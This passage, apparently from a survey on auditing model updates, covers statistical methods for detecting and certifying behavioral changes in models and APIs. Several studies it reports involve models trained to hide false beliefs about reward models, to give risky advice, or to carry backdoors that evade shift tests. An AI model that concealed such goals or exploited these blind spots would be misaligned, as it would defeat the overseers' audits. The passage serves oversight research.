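This score can hide the changes that matter most for safety. One of the models Kempf and colleagues studied was a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained to give risky financial advice. Both methods detected the harmful advice. The clearest description of it was 100% accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4%, so its combined score would be 0.034. Another description said that the model's answers were shorter. It was 94.2% accurate and had a frequency of 82.6%, for a score of 0.73. An auditor who ranked descriptions by the combined score would put the change in length far above the harmful advice.

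Neither method reported the main change in a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Both reported that the model's answers had become shorter and more repetitive, and the simpler method also reported that they contained more invented facts. These were real side effects of the training. The description of shorter answers applied to 83% of the prompts and was correct for 97% of those.

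A validated description therefore shows that two models differ, but the difference it describes may not be the one the developers trained. An auditor who saw only these descriptions might wrongly conclude that the training had failed to instill the assumption. An auditor checking a safety intervention could make the opposite mistake and take a list of well-supported differences as evidence that the intervention had worked.

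The prompts were the main reason for the failure. The model showed the assumption when asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to bring it out. Kempf and colleagues collected 200 answers to each of those 57 from both models. Fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user, and the difference between the models was not significant. A set of 513 especially suitable prompts gave the same result. The judge was also inconsistent. It labeled one answer containing the phrase "especially for women" as assuming a female user, but not another containing the same phrase.

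An auditor who knows what an intervention was meant to change can avoid much of this problem by writing down that change as a hypothesis and testing it on prompts chosen to reveal it. The auditor then doesn't need a language model to suggest the change, so open-ended descriptions are most useful for finding side effects. However, some side effects, such as Gemma's shorter answers, might have appeared after any similar fine-tuning.

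Counting can also confirm a description. According to both methods, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used more tables than the stable version. Kempf and colleagues then checked the answers and found tables in 13.9% of the preview's and 0.7% of the stable version's. Counting gives much stronger evidence than a judge's opinion, but it works only for differences that are easy to count. Kempf and colleagues conclude that neither method is ready to serve as a safety audit on its own.

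### Listing the words that training made likelier

A change that rarely appears in a model's answers may still affect its token probabilities. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) looks for such changes in the logits, the scores a language model gives every possible next token and then converts to probabilities. This requires more access to the model than reading its answers does, but it doesn't require access to the model's activations.

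They run both models on the same ordinary web text, typically the first 30 tokens of 1,000 documents. At each position, they subtract the old model's logit for every token from the new model's and list the 100 tokens with the largest increases. The tokens that appear on the most lists become the description of the change. If Δ(v) is the increase for token v, then

log(new probability of v / old probability of v) = Δ(v) − c,

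where c is the same for every token at that position. The tokens at the top of each list are therefore those whose probability grew by the largest factor, even if they are still very unlikely to appear in an answer.

Kocher and colleagues tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then trained to hide them. Reward models score other models' answers during training. One false belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. The method found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs without any prompts about them. The tokens it found depended on the choice of text. For example, multilingual text brought out color words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

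These tokens hint at a model's changes without describing them. "Chocolate" appeared on 12.5% of the lists, which might lead an auditor to ask about recipes, but the word doesn't show what the model believes about them. Kocher and colleagues could match tokens to beliefs because they already had the list of beliefs. An auditor without it would also have to consider "XYZ", which appeared on 10.4% of the lists, and "for", on 7.7%.

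Some of the misleading tokens reflected real but unintended changes that training had made to the probabilities. In a model trained on false facts about baking and computer code, one group of tokens consisted almost entirely of word fragments in capital letters, because the training documents had headings in capitals. In other models, mixing ordinary web text into the training data often made pornographic words more likely.

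Comparing average activations worked poorly when developers mixed unrelated text into the training data. Diff Mining did better on a family of small models trained on false baking advice. It found more relevant tokens at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much unrelated text as baking text, and an AI agent given its list of tokens identified the subject of the training more accurately. But Diff Mining ranks tokens by how much they increased, so it will return a list even if the only change is some harmless extra training.

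### Predicting the other model's decisions

None of these tests shows how much of a change a description leaves out. *VERBA* comes closer, for models that sort rows of a table into classes. A language model sees a sample of inputs with both classifiers' outputs and describes where the classifiers differ. Another language model then receives the description and one classifier's outputs on new inputs, and predicts the other classifier's outputs. A description that covers only part of the difference will lead to wrong predictions on the rest.

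*VERBA* reports overall accuracy of up to about 80% for decision trees that disagree on 20% to 25% of inputs. Copying the first model's outputs would already be right 75% to 80% of the time, so accuracy on the inputs where the models disagree is more informative. On a data set about blood donors, the best descriptions gave 70% accuracy on these inputs and 86% on the rest.

This data set has only two possible outputs, so a prediction that differs from the first model's output is a prediction that the models disagree. The description therefore led to correct predictions of disagreement on 70% of the inputs where the models disagreed, and to false ones on 14% of the inputs where they agreed. If the models disagree on 22.5% of inputs, about 59% of the predicted disagreements are real. When the language model writing the description could also read the trees, which an auditor of a black-box model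 could not do, the 70% rose to 75% and the 14% fell to 6%.

The same rates would be much less useful for a smaller change. If the moderation company's retraining changed 200 of 10,000 decisions, a description that worked as well as the one for blood donors would flag 140 of them. It would also wrongly flag about 1,370 of the 9,800 unchanged decisions, so the new model would treat only about one in eleven flagged posts differently. Predicting that the new model would repeat all of the old model's decisions would be right 98% of the time but would find none of the changes.

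## Testing for a change with and without a surrogate

A surrogate diff is a proper test when the auditor compares it with the differences that arise from refitting surrogates to the same model. This requires fitting several trees to each model instead of one. An auditor who can send the same inputs to both models can instead count how often their outputs differ, which is simpler and usually takes far fewer queries.

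### A permutation test on refitted trees

Suppose the auditor fits five trees to the old moderation model and five to the new one, each on its own fresh sample of 10,000 posts. The auditor then runs all ten trees on one large pool of posts and records, for every pair of trees, the share of posts on which they give different outputs. Of the 45 pairs, 20 join two trees of the same model and 25 join trees of different models. The test statistic is

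T = average distance between trees of different models − average distance between trees of the same model.

If the models are identical, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, and every division of the ten trees into two groups of five is equally likely to give the largest T. There are 252 ways to choose five trees from ten, but swapping the names of the groups leaves T unchanged, so only 126 divisions are distinct. The auditor calculates T for each of them, and the p-value is the share with a T at least as large as that of the real division into old and new.

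As a simple case, suppose any two trees of the same model differ on 4% of posts, and any two trees of different models differ on 5%.

| Trees exchanged between the two groups | Number of groupings | T, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None (the real grouping) | 1 | 1.00 |
| One from each | 25 | 0.28 |
| Two from each | 100 | −0.08 |

The real grouping has the largest T, so the p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. This is the smallest p-value that five refits per model can give. Distances in practice vary more, and some other groupings may have a T at least as large as the real one's, but the p-value stays below 0.05 if no more than five do. Four refits per model give 35 groupings and a smallest p-value of 0.029. Three give only 10 groupings, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1.

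The test is valid only if the two groups differ only in the model. If the auditor fits the old model's trees to January's posts and the new model's trees to July's, a change in what people post could produce a small p-value. If the auditor instead uses the same five samples for both models, trees fitted to the same sample tend to resemble each other, so the auditor can swap labels only within each matched pair. That leaves 16 distinct groupings, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625.

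The test controls false alarms with any measure of distance, but a functional distance works better. A structural distance counts predictively equivalent trees as different, which adds noise within each group and can hide a real change. It can also exaggerate a trivial change. In the earlier near-tie, changing about 0.1% of decisions would give the links test the 0.001 lead that the complaints test had. With 300,000 posts per refit, most of the old trees would then have complaints at the root and most of the new ones would have links. A functional distance ignores reordering that doesn't affect predictions, but it still measures the difference between trees, not models. Two shallow trees with different roots can disagree on many posts even when their models hardly ever do, so T does not estimate how much the model changed.

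A small p-value is evidence that the models treat some of the sampled traffic differently, but it does not confirm any particular rule in the new trees. The auditor might be looking at a new branch that blocks new accounts with many links, while the test has detected a change in how the model treats complaints. A large p-value is weak evidence that nothing changed. In the earlier example, where the leaf still allowed posts after retraining, no number of refits would reveal the change.

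The test also does not show whether the intervention caused the change. To test that, the auditor could retrain ten models, five with the intervention and five without it, fit one tree to each, and compare the trees in the same way.

### Counting disagreements directly

The auditor calculates a surrogate from the model's outputs, so the surrogate can't contain information about the model that those outputs lack (the data-processing inequality). The ten trees above required 100,000 outputs. If both models can process the same posts, the auditor can learn more from a small fraction of that many outputs.

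When two models disagree on a share d of posts, the chance that n random posts reveal no disagreement is (1 − d)ⁿ. For the 2% change in the moderation model, this chance falls below 5% at 149 posts. If the models' outputs are repeatable, a single disagreement proves that the models differ. But a 2% disagreement between two surrogate trees proves a change only if the trees' fidelities average more than 99%.

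The same formula limits how large an undetected change could be. If 1,000 posts reveal no disagreements, the auditor solves

(1 − d)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

and gets d ≈ 0.003, so the disagreement rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. A handy approximation is 3/n. If 30 of the 1,000 posts reveal a disagreement, an exact binomial calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.0% to 4.3%. With 300 disagreements in 10,000 posts, the interval narrows to about 2.7% to 3.4%.

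Using the same inputs for both models also makes it easier to measure the direction of a change. Let c be the number of posts that only the new model blocks and b the number that only the old model blocks. The disagreement rate is (b + c)/n, and the net change in the block rate is (c − b)/n, with standard error

√(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n.

*Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) uses this formula to compare language models' answers to 100 shared questions before and after fine-tuning. The formula gave standard errors 18% to 91% as large as those from treating the two sets of answers as unrelated.

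If the new moderation model newly blocks 25 of 1,000 posts and newly allows 5, the net change is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.54 points. If the auditor had given each model a different 1,000 posts, the standard error would have been about 1.9 points, and the auditor could not have distinguished a 2-point change from chance.

Direct counts need a correction when outputs are not fully repeatable. The auditor can run the old model twice on the same posts to find its self-disagreement floor, the rate at which an unchanged model gives different outputs for the same post. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that found self-disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. A 3% difference between two versions of such a model might be only noise.

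### When the outputs are random

A chatbot normally chooses each token at random from a probability distribution, so two long replies to the same prompt rarely match even if the model has not changed. The auditor therefore has to test whether the two models' replies come from the same distribution.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a statistic much like T. They collect several replies to each prompt from both models. Let S be the average number of positions at which two replies to the same prompt contain the same token. They then calculate

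S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 × S(old, new).

The test statistic is close to zero if the models are the same, and positive if replies from one model resemble each other more than they resemble the other model's. Shuffling the replies between the two groups gives a p-value.

With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% at a 5% significance level, so it detected a typical change about three times in four. The changes were watermarking and quantization, which saves memory by storing the weights less precisely. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on code and detected the change more than half the time from its continuations of Wikipedia passages. In the summer of 2024, they audited 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 gave replies that differed from those of the weights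 Meta had released.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one reply per prompt from the model under test, but they also need a copy of the reference model that they can run themselves. The test has four steps:

1. Send 100 prompts to the tested model once each, and to the reference model 100 times each.
2. Score every reply by how highly the reference model ranks its tokens, averaging the logarithms of the ranks.
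3. Find the percentile of the tested model's score among the reference model's 100 scores for the same prompt.
4. Check whether the 100 percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as they should be if the models are the same.

The table compares this test with Gao and colleagues' string comparison. Each used 100 replies from the tested model. For the middle columns, Zhu and colleagues mixed replies from the original model and a quantized version, then averaged each test's power over quantized shares from 0% to 100%. A test that couldn't detect quantization would score 0.05, its intended false alarm rate. The last column shows how often each test reported a difference when the same model ran on another type of graphics processor.

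| Model | 4-bit version (rank, string) | 8-bit version (rank, string) | Same model, other processor (rank, string) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64, 0.63 | 0.13, 0.16 | 9%, 14% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.59, 0.50 | 0.05, 0.09 | 6%, 14% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.39, 0.21 | 0.05, 0.04 | 6%, 8% |

Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit quantization. When only the hardware had changed, both tests reported a difference more often than the intended 5%, especially the string comparison. A trivial formatting difference affected the string comparison even more. When one service left out the space at the start of each reply, the string comparison reported a difference every time, compared with 21% of tests after the researchers restored the space.

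An auditor who can control the random seed can again count mismatches directly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) feeds a finished reply through a trusted copy of the model, using the seed that produced the reply, and checks at each position whether the copy would have chosen the same next token. Because the copy is always given the actual preceding text, one mismatch does not affect later comparisons. More than 98% of tokens matched between honest runs, and 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly.

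### Tests that detect very small changes

Other tests use much less text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and record the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens. They repeat this 10 times for each model, average each token's log probability, and run a permutation test on the mean absolute difference between the two models' averages. On a benchmark that included very small changes, this test had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test, and used about 50 tokens instead of about 49,000. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. However, only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through one large gateway returned log probabilities.

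In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get similar sensitivity from the output tokens alone. They look for prompts where two candidates for the first token are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change in the weights can make the model output one of them every time. The same sensitivity to small changes makes surrogate trees unstable, but here it helps detect a change in the model.

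The method needs several such prompts because a tie will often seem to have disappeared even when the model hasn't changed. If the model chooses between two tied tokens with equal probability, three replies will all contain the same token with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%. With five prompts and three replies to each, the method reached an AUC of 0.9, while the next-best method that uses only output text reached 0.61 at the same cost. In 23 days of monitoring 53 live services, the first method found eight lasting changes. One host's public records confirmed that it had started redirecting requests for Mistral 7B to a different model.

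These tests are well suited to detecting whether a provider has secretly replaced a model. They are less useful for judging a safety intervention, because the developers already know they changed the weights and need to find out whether a particular behavior changed, and by how much.

### Testing one behavior with a tolerance

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, score each reply for one behavior, such as toxicity, and ignore changes smaller than a chosen tolerance ε. Their test works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1, and after each prompt multiplies it by

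(1 + φ(old model's score) − φ(new model's score)) / exp(ε),

where φ is a small neural network trained on the earlier prompts to tell the two models' scores apart. If the change is within the tolerance, wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every prompt and stop as soon as wealth reaches 20, while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. If the bets gain 1% per prompt after the division by exp(ε), this takes about 300 prompts.

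In tests with zero tolerance, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models in stages. The test detected even the smallest of these changes in almost 80% of trials using up to 2,000 replies, and false alarms stayed below 5%. They warn that the test is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase.

Kaplan measures the size of a change by asking both models the same questions, having another language model classify the replies, and comparing the shares that count as aligned. To check the method, he compared two samples of replies from each of 40 unchanged models or settings. On questions about self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the 5% expected by chance. The smallest change the method would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. For one reasoning model this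 was about 3 percentage points, and halving it would take four times as many questions. When he finds no change, he reports how large a change he could have missed.

Even a careful direct test covers only the conditions in which the auditor runs it. Kaplan fine-tuned this reasoning model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, their rates of aligned answers to the self-interest questions differed by 1.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. With reasoning switched off, the rate was 30 points lower for the model trained on harmful advice.

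### What a surrogate can still contribute

A tree can help when the two models never processed the same posts. Suppose the auditor has only two logs, one of 1,000 posts that the old moderation model handled and one of 1,000 different posts that the new model handled. The overall block rates differ by about 2 points, roughly one standard error. But if a tree fitted to other data isolates posts with more than two links from week-old accounts, each log should contain about 20 of them. The old model allowed nearly all of these posts in its log and the new model blocked nearly all of those in its own, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The tree helps by pooling posts that are individually uninformative and directing the comparison to the group where the change is concentrated, though it adds no information about the models.

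A tree can also suggest which posts a change affects, which a p-value or a disagreement rate can't do. An auditor could read through 20 disagreements, but would struggle to find a pattern in 2,000. A direct difference tree can provide a candidate rule for where the models disagree, and the auditor can then test it on fresh posts that satisfy it. If the models disagree on 95 of 100 such posts, the true disagreement rate among posts that satisfy the rule, though not among other posts, is between about 89% and 98% with 95% confidence. This is much stronger evidence for the rule than the permutation test could provide.

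### When only the old surrogate survives

Sometimes the auditor can no longer query the old model because the company may have deleted it or a host may have redirected its address to a new model. If a surrogate tree of the old model and a record of the tree's fidelity remain, the auditor can still prove that the model has changed.

Let e₀ be the share of posts on which the old tree disagreed with the old model, and a the share on which the same tree disagrees with the new model. The auditor measures a by running the tree and the new model on the same posts. By the triangle inequality, a ≤ d + e₀, so

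d ≥ a − e₀.

Only one surrogate's error enters this bound, where a comparison of two trees has to allow for both.

The auditor also has to allow for sampling error. Suppose the old tree had 95% fidelity and matches the new model on only 93% of posts. If each percentage comes from 10,000 posts, the 2-point difference has a standard error of 0.34 points. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors from the difference gives a one-sided 95% lower limit of about 1.4% on the share of decisions that changed. With 1,000 posts for each percentage, the limit would be only about 0.25%.

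The bound works in only one direction, so the old tree still matching the new model on 95% of posts doesn't rule out a change. Up to 10% of decisions could have changed, because the tree's mistakes may now fall on different posts. Like the limits for two trees, the bound also requires both samples to come from the same distribution.

Archiving a sample of posts with the old model's outputs is better, because the auditor can then run the new model on those posts and count how often the two models disagree. The tree is most valuable when this is impossible, for example because the company had to delete its users' posts.

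For models with random outputs, the equivalent is an archive of repeated replies. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) store 1,000 replies to each of five simple prompts that ask a model to choose from a short list of items, such as letters, numbers or colors. To check a service later, they collect 50 new replies to each prompt and test whether the proportions have changed. For four models they studied closely, the test correctly distinguished the original from 15 substitutes more than 99.5% of the time. Each audit cost at most five cents.

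The stored replies are useful only if the settings stay the same. When Miao and colleagues kept the same model but changed its instructions or sampling settings, the test often detected a difference. With one DeepSeek model, it did so in at least 99% of tests after moderate changes such as asking for direct answers. The test cannot show whether the model, its instructions or other software caused the difference.

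### When a changed explanation counts as a fault

Some researchers interpret a changed explanation in the opposite way. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose an Explanation Reliability Index. They measure drift, the average distance between an explanation and the one produced after a small change, and calculate

reliability = 1 / (1 + drift).

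The index gives a perfect score of 1 for zero drift and 0.8 for a drift of 0.25. One version compares explanations of the same input from successive checkpoints of a model, or from models retrained with different seeds. An auditor using a surrogate diff would treat a large difference between checkpoints as evidence that the model changed, but under this index it counts as evidence that the explanation is unreliable.

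Sengupta and colleagues intend the index for small updates that preserve performance. That condition is too loose to separate the two interpretations, because models with similar accuracy can behave differently, as Prastalo and Jablonka's retrained chemistry classifiers did. An explanation that accurately tracked such differences would get a lower reliability score. A method that gave every feature the same importance for every model would score a perfect 1, so Sengupta and colleagues present the index as a complement to measures of faithfulness.

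The disagreement rate between two models helps an auditor interpret their surrogate trees. If two moderation models disagree on 0.06% of posts and their trees have different roots, the trees are more likely to differ because they are unstable than because the models behave differently. If the models disagree on 20% of posts, the auditor should be more concerned if the tree stays the same than if it changes, because an unchanged tree doesn't reflect the difference in behavior.

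## What it takes to certify a safety intervention

Comparing two models' outputs can show that a model changed and by how much. A company that announces a successful safety intervention usually means more than that, and its announcement may combine five claims, each needing its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a surrogate diff can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The model changed | More disagreements between the two models than an unchanged model has with itself | Proof, but only if the trees differ by more than their combined errors or by more than refits do |
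| It changed where intended | The same comparison on inputs inside a region described in advance | A rule to test, or proof if both trees are faithful inside the region |
| It changed little elsewhere | An upper limit on disagreements outside the region | Usually too loose a limit, because the trees' errors add to it |
| The intervention caused the change | Control models retrained in the same way without the intervention | Nothing on its own, because it compares only two models |
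| The result is safer | Labels or outcomes that show which outputs are harmful | Nothing on its own, because the trees only imitate outputs |

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose the retrained moderation model blocks nearly every post with more than two links from a week-old account, and its other decisions stay the same. The change is exactly where the company wanted it, but retraining on recent posts might have produced it even without the added scam examples. And if many of the newly blocked posts are appeals from new charities, the change may do more harm than good.

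A surrogate diff is a poor way to show that little changed outside the region. Even if the two trees give identical outputs there, their fidelity must average at least 97.5% to guarantee that the model's outputs changed on no more than 5% of those inputs. Directly counting how often the original and modified models disagree gives a tighter limit.

### Declaring the change before training

Usama and Qadir designed a certificate for the claim that a model changed little outside a chosen region of inputs. Before training, the developer commits to this region, where decisions are supposed to change. The region can be defined by a rule, a description in words that a fixed language model applies, or a score with a cutoff. The developer publishes a hash of the definition, a short code computed from its text. Any later edit would produce a different code, so the developer can't change the region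 unnoticed.

After training, every changed decision outside the region counts as leakage, including changes for the better. The certificate uses these quantities:

- m, the share of traffic inside the region
- c, the share of decisions inside the region that changed
- λ, the leakage rate, which is the share of decisions outside the region that changed
- d, the disagreement rate over all traffic

The total disagreement is the sum of the changes inside and outside:

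d = m × c + (1 − m) × λ

In the moderation example, the declared region is posts with more than two links from accounts less than a week old, about 2% of traffic. If the retraining changes every decision there and 1% of decisions elsewhere, then

d = 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0298.

The models disagree on about 3% of posts, and two-thirds of the changed decisions are inside the region.

A limit on total disagreement can't replace a limit on leakage. If the auditor required d to be below 1%, the retraining would fail even with no leakage, because the intended change alone is 2%. If the auditor allowed 3%, a model that made the same decisions on scams as before but changed 3% of its other decisions would pass. The certificate also has to include the size of the region, because a developer who defined the region as all traffic would have no leakage by definition.

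### A test that can stop early

Measuring leakage, like any count of disagreements, requires no labels. Usama and Qadir's simpler test works like the bets that Richter and colleagues use to detect shifts in toxicity. The auditor chooses a tolerance ε, starts with an imaginary wealth of 1, and runs both models on randomly sampled posts from outside the region. For a guessed leakage rate q below the tolerance, the auditor multiplies the wealth by

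(1 − q)/(1 − ε) if the models agree, and q/ε if they disagree.

With ε at 5% and q at 1%, each agreement multiplies the wealth by 1.042 and each disagreement multiplies it by 0.2. If the true leakage is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, and if leakage is higher, the average is below 1. The auditor issues the certificate when the wealth reaches 20, so an update with leakage of 5% or more has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever being certified. If the true leakage is 1%, certification takes roughly 120 posts.

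The auditor doesn't know the leakage in advance, so Usama and Qadir spread the initial wealth over ten guesses, with half on zero. At a tolerance of 2%, the test certifies an update with no leakage after 172 samples. No valid test could reliably certify it with fewer than about 149 samples on average. A more flexible version, which gives a limit for every tolerance at once, needs 451 samples.

Repeatedly checking a standard confidence limit would lead to many more wrong certifications than the betting test. In simulations with leakage exactly at the 2% tolerance, an auditor who recalculated the limit after every five samples wrongly certified 33% of updates, although the limit was supposed to be wrong only 5% of the time. The betting test wrongly certified 3.3%.

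### How far ordinary updates leak

Usama and Qadir trained language models on narrow tasks using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. They measured leakage on multiple-choice questions from eleven domains. For the updates that taught a subject or a filing rule, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared region.

Accuracy scores can hide changes in a model's answers. After an update trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, its accuracy on all other questions rose by 1.1 percentage points, but 9.9% of its answers to those questions had changed. About 4.4% went from wrong to right, 3.3% from right to wrong, and 2.2% from one wrong answer to another.

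The leaks are also hard to predict from an update's subject. Neither a language model's judgment of which questions were within the subject nor the questions' similarity to the training data predicted the outside changes much better than chance (AUC 0.42 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance). For the subject updates, the old model's uncertainty predicted these changes much better (AUC 0.86 to 0.91). An auditor looking for side effects of a medical update should therefore sample questions the old model was uncertain about, rather than questions that sound medical.

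### Training that keeps the change inside

Leakage closely tracked the KL divergence between the old and new models' answer probabilities on questions outside the region. Across 256 trained versions, the rank correlation was 0.94. There is a mathematical reason for this. If g is the gap between the old model's two most likely answers, an update can reverse the decision only if

KL ≥ g²/2.

When the old moderation model gives "allow" a probability of 0.6 and "block" 0.4, the gap is 0.2, and a divergence of 0.02 can be enough to change which label is more likely. When the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, the gap is 0.9, and the divergence must be at least 0.405.

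Usama and Qadir therefore tried penalizing the divergence during training, which they call anchoring. The new model also sees unlabeled prompts of the kind it will receive in use, and training minimizes

loss on the task + β × average KL divergence from the old model on those prompts.

The table shows leakage with β at 1. The last column shows whether any anchored version received a 5% certificate, which in some cases required a β of 10. The knowledge edits replaced 400 facts with false ones, and their training data also included 400 unchanged facts.

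| Model and update | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, anchored | 5% certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 9.9% | 3.3% | Yes |
| Qwen, legal | 9.5% | 2.2% | Yes |
| Qwen, filing rule | 21.8% | 1.6% | Yes |
| Qwen, knowledge edits | 12.1% | 2.8% | Yes |
| Llama, medical | 15.9% | 5.2% | Yes |
| Llama, legal | 15.6% | 3.1% | Yes |
| Llama, filing rule | 30.5% | 2.7% | Yes |
| Llama, knowledge edits | 32.1% | 5.7% | No |

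None of the ordinary versions in the table was certified. The anchored medical, legal and filing-rule updates were certified after 200 to 1,750 samples, and again on questions that Usama and Qadir had held back during development. Anchoring also worked for most of the reinforcement learning updates, for full fine-tuning in small steps, and for a 72-billion-parameter model, but it mostly failed on Mistral 7B.

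Anchoring can weaken the intended change. It left the filing rule intact but reduced Qwen's gain on medical questions from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2. Three anchored medical updates that received certificates showed no clear medical benefit on the held-back questions. A certificate for low leakage is not evidence that an intervention worked, because an update that did nothing would easily receive one.

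A low average can also hide a group of inputs on which nearly every decision changed. One anchored knowledge edit changed 5.3% of outside decisions on Qwen, but it changed about 90% of answers about entities related to the edited ones. A moderation model with 1% leakage could have reversed every decision in a language that accounts for 1% of traffic. Usama and Qadir recommend declaring such groups in advance and certifying each separately.

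Leakage can also accumulate. The total drift outside all the declared regions is at most the sum of the leakage from each update, so after 20 updates with 5% leakage each, the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing useful. After four successive ordinary updates, 19.0% of Qwen's decisions outside all four regions had changed, as had 41.1% of Llama's. With anchoring, the figures were 4.3% and 5.8%.

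### The floor under any certificate

No certificate based on raw outputs can guarantee a leakage rate below the model's self-disagreement floor, which is the rate at which its outputs change when the same inputs are run again. Usama and Qadir measured this floor by re-batching the inputs, and it depends heavily on the kind of output.

| Output compared | Changed by re-batching alone |
|---|---|
| Letter chosen in a multiple-choice question | 0.4–1.2% |
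| Written answer to a multiple-choice question | 0.2–0.5% |
| Refusal of an unsafe prompt | 0.3–1.0% |
| Short factual answer | 4.6–5.2% |
| Final answer to a math problem | 4.0–6.8% |
| Substance of an open-ended chat reply | 11–21% |

One altered token in a long reply can change everything after it. Another language model judged whether the substance of the chat replies had changed, and nobody measured that model's error rate, so the 11% to 21% figure is approximate. Even so, it is far above any tolerance a developer would want to promise. Tiny random changes to the weights altered 23% to 28% of replies, and no version of any update could be certified at a tolerance of 5% or even 10%.

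This matters for safety training because much of it concerns open-ended conversation. A developer can still certify a yes-or-no summary of the replies, such as whether the model refused. The low floor for refusals suggests that this is practical. But such a certificate would not cover what the model says when it complies.

### Showing that the intervention caused the change

Ordinary retraining also changes a model's decisions, so a developer needs control models to show that the intervention caused the change. For the moderation model, the controls should start from the same old model and train for the same number of steps on the same recent posts, with ordinary posts in place of the added scams. If the controls also begin to block posts from new accounts that contain many links, the scam examples did not cause that change.

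Many outside changes may have little to do with an update's purpose. Usama and Qadir found that 74% to 85% of the outside decisions changed by the medical and legal updates also changed in at least two other models they examined, including public ones trained for other purposes. Most were close decisions that almost any training might have reversed. By contrast, 38% to 53% of the filing-rule update's outside changes were unique to it.

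One control run is not enough, because runs of the same recipe can differ widely. When Usama and Qadir taught Qwen the filing rule by reinforcement learning, leakage was 19.7% with one random seed and 8.6% with another. A developer who ran the intervention with the second seed and the control with the first could have concluded that the intervention reduced leakage, even if it had no effect.

Suppose the company trains three models with the scam examples and three without, and predicts in advance that the first group will let fewer scams through. If the examples make no difference, there is a 1 in 20 chance that all three models trained with them will do better than all three controls. Retraining six large language models could be far too expensive. In that case, the company should claim only that the model changed during the update.

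### Showing that the result is safer

The two models' outputs are not enough to determine whether a change is an improvement. For the moderation model, people would have to check which of the newly blocked posts were scams. For an intervention against bias, auditors need to know how often each group receives a wrong decision.

Even with good labels, an auditor can easily declare an improvement that didn't happen. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) studied audits that run an updated model and the original on the same labeled cases. In each reporting period, the auditor measures each model's gap between two groups' error rates, ignoring which group is worse off, and subtracts the original model's gap from the updated model's. The average of these differences over all periods is the estimated change in disparity. Ceross and Zhu simulated the populations, so they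 could calculate the true change and check each audit's conclusion against it.

In one setting, 2,000 audits each covered ten periods with 1,250 cases per period. An audit counted as showing a reduction only if its whole 95% interval was below −0.5 percentage points. The interval was constructed in two standard ways, both using 10,000 random resamples of the audit data. The percentile method takes the middle 95% of the resampled estimates, and the basic method reflects that interval around the original estimate. For example, if the estimate is −1.0 and the percentile interval runs from −1.4 to 0, the basic interval runs from −2.0 to −0.6. The two intervals are equally wide, but only the basic one counts as showing a reduction, because the percentile interval extends above −0.5.

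| Method | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | Wrongly declared reductions | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 78 | 3 | 0 | 1,919 |
| Basic | 376 | 43 | 13 | 1,581 |

The basic method was wrong in about 2% of all audits and about 10% of those that reached a conclusion. The second figure matters more because a company is unlikely to publicize an inconclusive audit. In other settings, the basic method's intervals were sometimes more reliable than the other method's, so neither method is safe to use without checking it for the case in question.

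More data doesn't always solve the problem, because estimated gaps tend to be too large when the true gap is small. Suppose the original model treats two groups identically, the update creates a gap of 5 points, and each period has 500 relevant cases from one group and 2,000 from the other. The measured gap can't fall below zero, so chance differences in the sample make the original model appear to have a gap of about 2 points. The measured increase would therefore average only 3 points. Averaging over ten periods would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 5.

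Even a real reduction in the gap may not help anyone, because a gap can close when the better-treated group starts to receive worse decisions. In an employment example with census records, Ceross and Zhu found that updating reduced the average gap in false positives between Black and white people by 0.7 points when every record counted equally. When each record was weighted by the number of people it represented, the gap grew by 0.5 points. The false positive rate for Black people rose under both weightings. An audit should therefore report each group's error rates alongside the gap. In the earlier bias-mitigation example, the improved overall ratio may also have hidden a change in the wrong direction for one group.

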